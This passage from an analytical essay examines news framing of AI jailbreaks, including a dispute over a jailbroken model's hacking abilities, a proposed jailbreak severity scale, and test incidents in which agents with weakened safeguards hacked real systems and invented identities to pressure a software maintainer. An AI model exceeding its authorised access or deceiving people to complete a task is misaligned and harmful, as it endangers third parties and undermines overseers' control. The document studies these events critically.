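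Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's side, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, presented on X. Sacks said the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that Anthropic could hardly call such a bypass unimportant, since it had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

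Officials also had reasons that didn't depend on the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for Semafor that one was a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this in their talks about Fable. The order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. That makes more sense if officials were worried about the underlying model as well as a gap in Fable's defences.

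Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained. If the test code contained only flaws that ordinary models can find, the results could not show whether the same technique would make Fable 5 find flaws that only Mythos can. To settle this, testers would need to try the technique on much harder code and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Neither side has published such a test.

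### What outside experts thought

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped the US government renegotiate international export rules for hacking tools. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. She considered this ordinary defensive work, because someone protecting a system has to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders.

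Moussouris commented at Anthropic's invitation, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. She also believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but if she was right, almost none of them had read the report. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals need from AI models, but not of what Amazon found. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good".

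Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that in a demonstration he had used a less powerful Claude model to lock a machine with ransomware. He meant that restricting one model was futile. But his demonstration could equally support stricter safeguards on other models, and Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about every leading model.

The British result is the best public evidence for the officials' fears. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's claim of progress towards one. But Anthropic also said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced benign answers or minor findings, which is harder to reconcile with the British result, in which a model using tools took malicious steps. Anthropic may have judged those steps minor, or it may not yet have received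 the details. There is no sign that the government relied on the British work.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nothing could be done, though correct that a fix would hurt defenders. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that shut them out.

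### Narrow and universal jailbreaks as a policy question

The government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic thinks that probably no company can build such safeguards, and many security experts agree. If a single jailbreak is enough reason to withdraw a model, regulators could withdraw every leading model. A workable rule needs some way to tell which jailbreaks matter.

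Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three groups. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would block only as a precaution. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through, and it calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin. The more serious groups are narrow jailbreaks, which unblock something harmful, and universal ones. Anthropic classed the Amazon bypass as minor.

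This division explains why a company might treat a jailbreak as routine while still calling its safeguards strong. But a jailbreak is "narrow" if it unblocks only a few things, however harmful they are. A technique that worked on only one target would be narrow even if the target were a power grid. Anthropic relied on the word "narrow" in its June statement, though its stronger argument was that other models could already do the same.

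### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CERT/CC had already been recording jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, but the industry had no agreed way to grade them. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a standard measure of severity because nobody will ever fully solve them. It draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps organisations decide what to repair first.

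The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools already do the same | It produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
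| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

An assessor adds the scores to reach a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. But if capability gain is zero, they record CJS-0 without working out the other three scores.

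Anthropic's appendix illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero. The assessor would then have gone on to the other axes, and the jailbreak would have rated as more severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same discovery, the gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

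If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Fable bypass is also CJS-0, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code. The assessor would stop at the first axis and not score discoverability, where the technique might have scored high because it needed no unusual wording.

By the government's account, the bypass unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos. Capability gain would then score at or near 4, the maximum, and breadth would score high because Mythos can attack many kinds of software. The manual steps might lower the score for ease of weaponisation, but the total would probably still put the bypass at CJS-3 or CJS-4. The two sides could therefore reach opposite ends of the same scale because they disagree about what the bypass unlocked, which has to be established before it can be scored.

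Moussouris defended Fable 5 partly by saying that nobody could remove the behaviour without damaging the model. But the draft lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level.

The zero-gain rule makes sense for a single finding, since blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. But as rival companies release more capable models with weaker safeguards, the baseline rises and the same jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower, even though attackers overall have become better equipped. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the comparison models, which in June was Anthropic, a company with an obvious interest in the result.

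### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its staff will help officials run tests before release. It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. And it will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

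Anthropic described some of these commitments as a continuation of existing work, but they are less voluntary than they sound. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity to the government.

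### How news outlets told the story

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw a copy of Lutnick's 12 June letter but emphasised different things. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, focused on the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, and treated this stated risk as the reason for the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, treated the risk as a claim that needed support. It reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on technology useful for foreign intelligence.

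The table codes five stories by the four framing questions.

| Story | Problem | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn (Reuters), 16 June | Hostile states might use the models | A reported bypass | Neither side clearly | A negotiated solution |
| Herrera and Nolan, Fortune | A sudden crackdown with wide effects | Amazon's warning, after months of hostility | Divided, with more criticism of the government | A deal and a way to judge future jailbreaks |
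| Axios, 15 June | A breakdown in relations | Clashing personalities | Mostly Anthropic, in officials' words | Better safeguards, or a better attitude |
| Tom's Hardware | Hacking abilities in the wrong hands | A jailbreak left unfixed | Anthropic, according to Sacks | A patch |
| CyberScoop | Defenders lose a useful tool | A misguided order | The government | Rules set by Congress |

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), published on 15 June, presented the affair as a quarrel more than any other coverage did. One source suggested that it might come down to an "attitude fix". The source also complained that Anthropic had enlisted Moussouris, an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". The story is useful for understanding how officials were thinking, but not for judging whether the bypass was dangerous.

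Politico reconstructed the calls between Amodei and officials. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Politico reported that officials regarded the controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Politico also reported that officials felt they had "proof" in Amazon's findings, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. This explains their confidence, but readers could not see the document containing those findings.

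The BBC led with the government's "security concerns" and recalled that Anthropic had called its own program "too powerful", a fair reminder of how the company had promoted the danger of its models. Willison, a programmer, said that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months about uniquely dangerous hacking models and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help secure code.

The trade press was generally more precise about the jailbreak. In the headline of *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, ITPro described the risk as something the US government "claims", and SecurityWeek distinguished the model's refusals from its classifiers. SiliconANGLE was less careful, reporting Anthropic's defence as a reply to the British findings, although the technique the company described matches the Amazon report.

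### Why there was no monster in this story

None of these outlets suggested that the jailbreak had shown what Fable 5 really wanted. Three phrases came close, but in context they were all about access to a product. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) refers to the model's possible return "to the wild", as if it were an animal. The open letter's slogan, "Free Fable", makes it sound like a prisoner, and Pliny's "liberated" is similar to the stories that described DAN as a censored speaker.

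In the oddest case, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Researchers would read that as a claim about the model's goals. The actual changes were a new classifier and closer cooperation with officials, so Lutnick was describing changes to the product and the company rather than to the model's goals.

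The simplest explanation, which also applied to the grandmother's recipe, is that nobody could quote the output as a confession. It was code and repairs, and this time the prompts didn't ask for a persona. The story also already had many people to write about, including a chief executive who warned the government about a company his own firm had invested in. Officials and security specialists supplied most of the quotations, and they were arguing about access and damage. With so few stories, it is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered, but the headlines would probably have been very different if Fable 5 had threatened its testers.

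### Who decided, and on what evidence

It was fair to describe the jailbreak as a security flaw, but doing so made the need for the government's order seem more settled than it was. In a story that begins with a flaw and ends with a patch, the order looks like the natural step in between. Sy and Hudgins introduced their PBS report by saying the government had cited "security concerns", a phrase that could cover anything from a minor bug to a weapon.

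Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish its order. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Politico's source claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan described the warning as almost accidental. Readers could not tell from these accounts whether Amazon was an official tester, a worried customer or a competitor. It was in some sense all three, since it also sells its own AI models.

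Other reporters focused on the decision itself. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) treated the order as an unprecedented use of export law. Rep. Liccardo raised the same issue in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who favours tighter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that such decisions need a transparent process and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

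In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions about the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that there had been no review across government departments, and that Kessler said the law did not require one. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

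Anthropic says that researchers at that same centre tested its original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't prove that the centre opposed the order, because Anthropic did not say when the researchers reached that view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But if Kessler's evaluation exists in writing, it would show what the government, on 12 June, thought the bypass could do, and whether anyone had compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the order.

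## Which outlets chose which frame, and what the choice does to readers

Journalists had described DAN, Sydney and a fine-tuned GPT-4o as revealing a monster, but nobody described the Fable 5 jailbreak that way. The frame could depend on the outlet, the kind of article or what the chatbot produced. The table classifies sixteen of the stories described so far by frame, with separate columns for headline and body because the two often differ.

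| Outlet | Type | Case | Frame in the headline | Frame in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | General newspaper | DAN | Hidden mind | Mostly security flaw |
| Daily Mail | Tabloid | DAN | Hidden mind | Hidden mind |
| Tom's Guide | Consumer technology | DAN | Hidden mind | Mixed |
| Vice | General, online | DAN | Security flaw | Mixed |
| Fortune, carrying Bloomberg | Business | DAN and other jailbreaks | Game | Game, with some security |
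| MSPoweruser | Consumer technology | Sydney's leaked rules | Security flaw | Security flaw |
| The New York Times | First-person column | Sydney's declaration of love | The writer's reaction | Hidden mind |
| TIME | General magazine | Sydney's threats | Hidden mind | Hidden mind |
| Kotaku | Games | Grandma exploit | Security flaw | Security flaw, told as a joke |
| Dark Reading | Security trade | The grandmother's locket | Security flaw | Security flaw |
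| Windows Central | Consumer technology | SupremacyAGI | Hidden mind | Security flaw |
| The Wall Street Journal | Opinion | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Hidden mind | Hidden mind |
| NBC News | Broadcaster | Weapons instructions | Security flaw | Security flaw |
| International Business Times UK | General, online | Grok repeating insults | Hidden mind | Security flaw |
| Tom's Hardware | Consumer technology | Fable 5 | Security flaw | Security flaw |
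| CyberScoop | Security trade | Fable 5 | Security flaw | Security flaw, with doubts about its severity |

This is a hand-picked set that favours prominent and unusual stories. It can suggest patterns to test, but it can't show what share of jailbreak coverage used either frame.

### Outlet, genre and output

Seven of the headlines suggest a hidden mind, but only three of the articles under them do so throughout: the Daily Mail's, TIME's and the opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal. None of the articles under the seven security headlines argues for a hidden mind, although Vice's goes part of the way. A headline has to attract readers in about a dozen words, and "evil twin" does that better than an explanation of how a model continues text.

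The choice of frame seems to depend more on the case than on the type of outlet, though sixteen stories are too few to separate the two effects. Dark Reading and CyberScoop, both security trade publications, kept to the security frame throughout, but they were covering a CAPTCHA and a dispute over code, which hardly anyone reported as signs of a hidden mind. Security Today, also a trade publication, covered a more theatrical case and put DAN's "dark side" in its headline like everyone else. NBC News, a general broadcaster, reported on weapons instructions as dryly as any trade publication.

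Opinion and first-person pieces took stronger positions for and against the hidden-mind frame than news reports did. Kevin Roose's column and the Journal's "monster" piece gave two of the fullest versions of it, while James Vincent's essay in The Verge disputed it outright. News reporters more often suggested a hidden mind only in a headline or an occasional verb, with TIME the main exception. Roose also had two hours of conversation to draw on, which a reporter summarising a security notice does not.

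The model's output predicts the frame better than the other two factors do. Kotaku's coverage of DAN and the grandma exploit already suggested this. The Wall Street Journal's coverage varied in the same way, and house style can't explain a difference within one newspaper. In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, Molloy quotes a notification the paper sent subscribers in July 2025, saying that ChatGPT had "admitted" to fuelling a man's delusions "in a stunning moment of self reflection". A year later, the paper's report on people who got poison and weapon recipes from ChatGPT was about those people and how OpenAI had dealt with them.

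### Counts from thousands of articles

Large studies of AI news suggest that the hidden-mind frame is rarer than the famous cases make it seem. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 English-language articles on AI published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. They used software to narrow these to 1,631 articles about language models and to find 2,188 sentences in which the model was the grammatical subject.

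The researchers then separated two kinds of wording. Agentic wording describes the model as doing something, as in "ChatGPT writes essays". Mentalistic wording also attributes a mind to it, as in "ChatGPT believes". They found agentic wording in 742 of the 1,631 articles (45.5%) and mentalistic wording in 144 (8.8%). Human coders agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.76 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

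Some of the mentalistic wording in the study was hostile to the technology, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters", so this wording isn't always hype. But writers rarely corrected the impression of agency. Nguyen and Wischnewski found a denial of it in only 6.19% of the sentences.

They detected no wording that attributed feelings to a model, which is surprising for a period that includes Sydney. The method may explain this, because a search for sentences about language models could easily miss one whose subject is "Bing" or "Sydney". An article can also attribute a feeling to a chatbot by quoting its "I love you", even if the reporter's own verbs don't.

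Shardlow, Williams and colleagues got a very different total in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*. They found "some form" of anthropomorphic description in 88% of a year's news articles about language technology. That category is much broader than explicit claims about a mind. They also found such description in 74% of research abstracts, so journalists may be repeating researchers' vocabulary as often as they add their own.

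A corpus study by Mackiewicz, Aune and colleagues supports the lower figure. They found that news writers seldom paired AI or ChatGPT with mental verbs. The most common pairing for AI was "needs", often in the ordinary sense of needing data, so counting every "needs" as a wish would overstate the problem.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with articles from the six months after. The sample was 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the Daily Mail, the BBC and CNN. Software labelled the role that AI played in each sentence, such as speaker or thinker.

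| Measure | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with human-like wording for AI | 190 (3.22%) | 1,011 (2.33%) |
| Articles with at least one danger-related expression | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences that made AI the source of danger, first annotator | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences that made AI the source of danger, second annotator | 31% | 67.5% |

Human-like wording became a smaller share of the coverage, but coverage grew so much that readers saw about five times as much such wording. The measure is imperfect because it counted only sentences in which the word "AI" itself filled the human role, so "ChatGPT confessed" would not qualify, while "AI can learn" might. In a separate comparison, Ryazanov and colleagues found that writers tended to present ChatGPT as a participant in a conversation and AI as a tool.

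Their figures on danger relate more directly to the two frames. Much of the growth came from specific misuse, such as AI-assisted fraud, the kind of harm a security-flaw story covers. Vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. So fear of the technology grew during the months of DAN and Sydney, but human-like language did not increase to match.

AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng, Gligoric and colleagues published in 2024, supports the gap between headlines and articles. It hides the word for the AI system in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the space:

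A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

A score of zero means "she" or "he" is as likely as "it", and a positive score means a human pronoun is more likely. If the human pronouns have a probability of 20% and "it" has 10%, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues found higher scores in news headlines than in the research papers behind the stories. They did not compare the headlines with the articles underneath, so this is only partial confirmation.

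The large studies don't support a simple contrast between quality papers and tabloids. In Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample, mentalistic wording was over-represented in The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP, none of which is a tabloid. The use of such wording didn't vary significantly by region.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, found a sharper division between national and regional newspapers. They scored 1,682 headlines from ten American and European papers on an index of "AI anxiety" based on nine features, including making AI the agent, giving it human verbs, mentioning threats and using clickbait. After ChatGPT's release, the index fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. It tended to rise more in papers that had suddenly multiplied their AI coverage, and the researchers concluded that sustained coverage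 and expertise matter more than prestige.

This would explain the security press's best coverage, since reporters who have covered software flaws for years already know how to write about another. But the index is a rough measure. It combines human-like verbs with question marks and readability, its internal reliability was low (0.587 out of 1), and some regional papers contributed few headlines. The Manchester Evening News ranked highest overall even though it rarely made AI the agent.

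An outlet's politics might also affect its choice of frame. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed articles on AI's harms from six countries, drawn from 31,252 they had downloaded. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental risks. If that pattern held for jailbreaks, right-leaning outlets would run more security-flaw stories. But The European Conservative's article on DAN presented the chatbot as a censored truth-teller, perhaps because the chatbot's own politics were in dispute.

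None of these studies separated jailbreaks from other AI news, and none covers anything after 2024. They can show that explicit talk of minds is uncommon in AI news as a whole, but jailbreak stories could be an exception, because jailbroken chatbots often produce such talk themselves.

### Molloy's argument

The Journal's notification was for a story about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man who came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that he had found a way to travel faster than light. Hospitals treated him several times for manic episodes. His mother then asked the chatbot to "self-report what went wrong", and it produced the text that the Journal called an admission in its notification.

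Molloy points out that the article had much better evidence about the company. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its model was too flattering, and Miles Brundage, a former employee, said that OpenAI and other companies had not made the problem a priority and were trading it off against new releases. Molloy would have led with that. When a car's brakes fail, newspapers investigate the manufacturer and don't treat the car as able to apologise.

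Molloy argues that this kind of wording benefits companies and news outlets but not the public. Companies get a product that sounds cleverer than it is and somebody else to blame when it fails, and news outlets get a better headline. Molloy's main historical example is Sydney, where a week of stories about the chatbot's feelings replaced questions about why Microsoft had released it. Molloy proposes naming the company and describing what its product generated. This takes effort even for specialists. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she has to search her drafts for every use of "AI" as a noun.

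The Sydney example is weaker than Molloy suggests, because TIME's hidden-mind story also blamed the companies. A writer can believe a chatbot has a hidden mind and still blame whoever built it. Leaving the company out is a separate choice, though the Grok "apology" stories show how easily writers make it once the chatbot is the subject of the sentence.

*Framing Generative AI* (2026) studied coverage in two newspapers, The New York Times and the Journal. It found that they pointed to society more often than to individuals when they discussed who had caused the ethical problems of generative AI or should solve them. A story can therefore leave out the company even when no chatbot confesses to anything.

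### Experiments on blame

Molloy's argument depends on the claim that readers who blame the chatbot more will blame the company less. Petersen and Almor found that calling a system an agent or an instrument changes how people divide responsibility. Their finding makes Molloy's claim plausible but doesn't settle who benefits.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues tested the same contrast in wording in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They started from a portrait made with AI that Christie's had auctioned for $432,500. Participants read about an artwork and divided responsibility among the people involved. When the text described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, participants held the artist less responsible and the system's developer more responsible.

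In a jailbreak, the user's role is roughly like the artist's, and the AI company's is like the technologist's. If the result also held for jailbreaks, describing the chatbot as an agent would shift blame from the user to the company, the reverse of what Molloy fears. But an art sale is mostly about credit, and people may divide credit and blame differently.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) is closer to the press cases because it concerns harm. In three studies, participants judged wrongdoing that involved AI, in scenarios based on real events such as software putting racist labels on photographs. In some versions, Joo made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed the AI more when they thought it had more of a mind.

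Whether the company received less blame depended on how Joo asked. When participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to the AI meant giving less to the company, but when they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. People seem able to blame an AI without excusing its maker, unless they have to divide the blame between them.

News may force that choice more often than a questionnaire does, because a headline usually has a single subject, and a reader who stops there sees only one possible party to blame. Molloy's warning is therefore worth taking seriously for headlines and notifications in particular, but it is less persuasive for long articles that name the company, its decisions and the people it harmed. Neither experiment used a news story about a jailbreak, and a made-up hobby is a much cruder cue than a two-hour transcript. Ryazanov and colleagues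 also cite a study by Inie and colleagues in which human-like language did not necessarily make people trust a technology more, which is one of the effects critics of such language fear.

### Agents that nobody had told to attack

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 fit neither frame well. Both involved agents, models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. No user had jailbroken them or asked for what they did, but their testers had weakened or switched off safeguards to measure how well they could hack.

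In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) described a second case, in which agents working on a hacking challenge took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

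Many headlines presented the agents as rebels. Germany's international broadcaster ran Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), although the story quotes OpenAI as calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "significant security incident". In Fortune, the headline of Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) left out "rogue" but said the models had acted secretly and "in order to cheat". By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) put the same news in the language of an accident report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) made the hack sound like a slip and mentioned the lowered guardrails in its second paragraph.

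The August incident is a better test of whether the type of outlet predicts the frame, because many journalists covered the same report in the same week. Their choices didn't follow the expected pattern. The security trade site SecurityBrief UK used "rogue actions" in its headline for Lagonsin (2026), *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. CBS News, a general broadcaster, chose a milder headline, *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026). Elsewhere in the trade press, the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, at least mentioned the lab, though "misbehaving" likens the agents to disobedient pupils.

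Several outlets used both frames at once. The Irish Times ran *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) above a summary that blamed designers who "failed to account for capability of their creations". Scientific American put "rogue" in quotation marks on the page, but gave search results and shared links the more cautious title *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Readers could therefore have reached the same article through different frames.

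A smaller group of writers blamed the tests. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters turned off. The summary of Chris O'Brien's (2026) TechRadar opinion piece, *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes the incidents to "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode argues that the word "rogue" markets the software and distances executives from their failures. Bode quotes Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, who said the models "didn't develop their own agenda" but pursued a set objective further than their operators expected.

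The case for blaming the test is strong. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked, and didn't tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its limits. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

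But AISI also found that faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. The counts in its report allow a rough comparison between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

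If the test alone were to blame, the models should have differed less than they did. The comparison has flaws, though. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally, and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Still, this is better evidence of a disposition than any of the transcripts in the DAN or Sydney stories, because nobody asked for deception and there were other models to compare.

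The agent's behavior shows a tendency to keep looking for ways to finish the task, including deceiving people, but it isn't evidence of hostility or a wish to be free. The institute couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was contacting real people, so even "deception" needs a caveat. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks the tendency may be hard to remove, because it has appeared in models from several developers even though they have billions of dollars in incentives to fix it.

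After Bode's essay appeared, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that training had reinforced similar rule-breaking in a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. It called the incident a "warning shot". The report supports Bode's view that people were at fault, since people design the training. But the reinforced rule-breaking also means the fault was partly in the model, and a more secure test environment would have contained that fault without removing it.

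Molloy's rules for plain language exclude even the word "behavior" and allow a chatbot only "outputs". A report that followed them would say that a government institute's software had sent messages to a programmer. This would be true, but readers would not learn that one model had done such things in about a fifth of its runs while most of the others never had. Willison's sentence has the same weakness, though it was a useful correction to the headlines around it.

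The trade site iTnews avoided both problems. Its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), names the model, what it did and where, and the line beneath describes it as a "model without safety filters". This tells readers about an action they can check and the human decision that made it possible, without claiming anything about what the model wanted.

The choice of frame affects what response readers will expect. Those who have read only about a flawed test will expect a better test, while those who have read only about a rogue model will expect its makers to retrain or withdraw it. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI is working on both its tests and its models, with more isolated test environments and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development.

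## What each frame implies for liability and regulation

When a jailbroken chatbot contributes to harm, people may blame the user who misused it, the company whose safeguard failed, or the model that gave the answer. A story about a security flaw can support blaming the user, the company or both. A story about a hidden mind tends to direct blame at the model, but courts and regulators can hold only a person or an organisation responsible.

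### Why nobody can sue the model

A language model cannot own money, pay a fine or be a party to a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage, but the EU never created that status. Utah and Idaho have since passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

Companies have occasionally tried to blame the machine. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay.

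A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. Arguing that a user misused the system may therefore still help its defence considerably.

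Plaintiffs can also describe models as acting alone while suing the companies behind them. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits describe a series of cyberattacks in which AI models "acted without human intervention", but the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, wrote that the law had "a lot of catching up to do" on who is responsible for such attacks. That is fair if the problem is proving which company decision led to an agent's conduct, but there is little doubt that a court would accept a company, rather than a model, as the defendant.

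### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege in their *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2025) that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

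OpenAI answered in November. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes its list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company pointed to rules against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI argued Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings.

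The company also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Carrier Management (2025) reports that OpenAI said Adam had shown risk factors for several years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If a court accepted this argument, which is separate from the misuse defence, it would matter much less who got round the safeguards.

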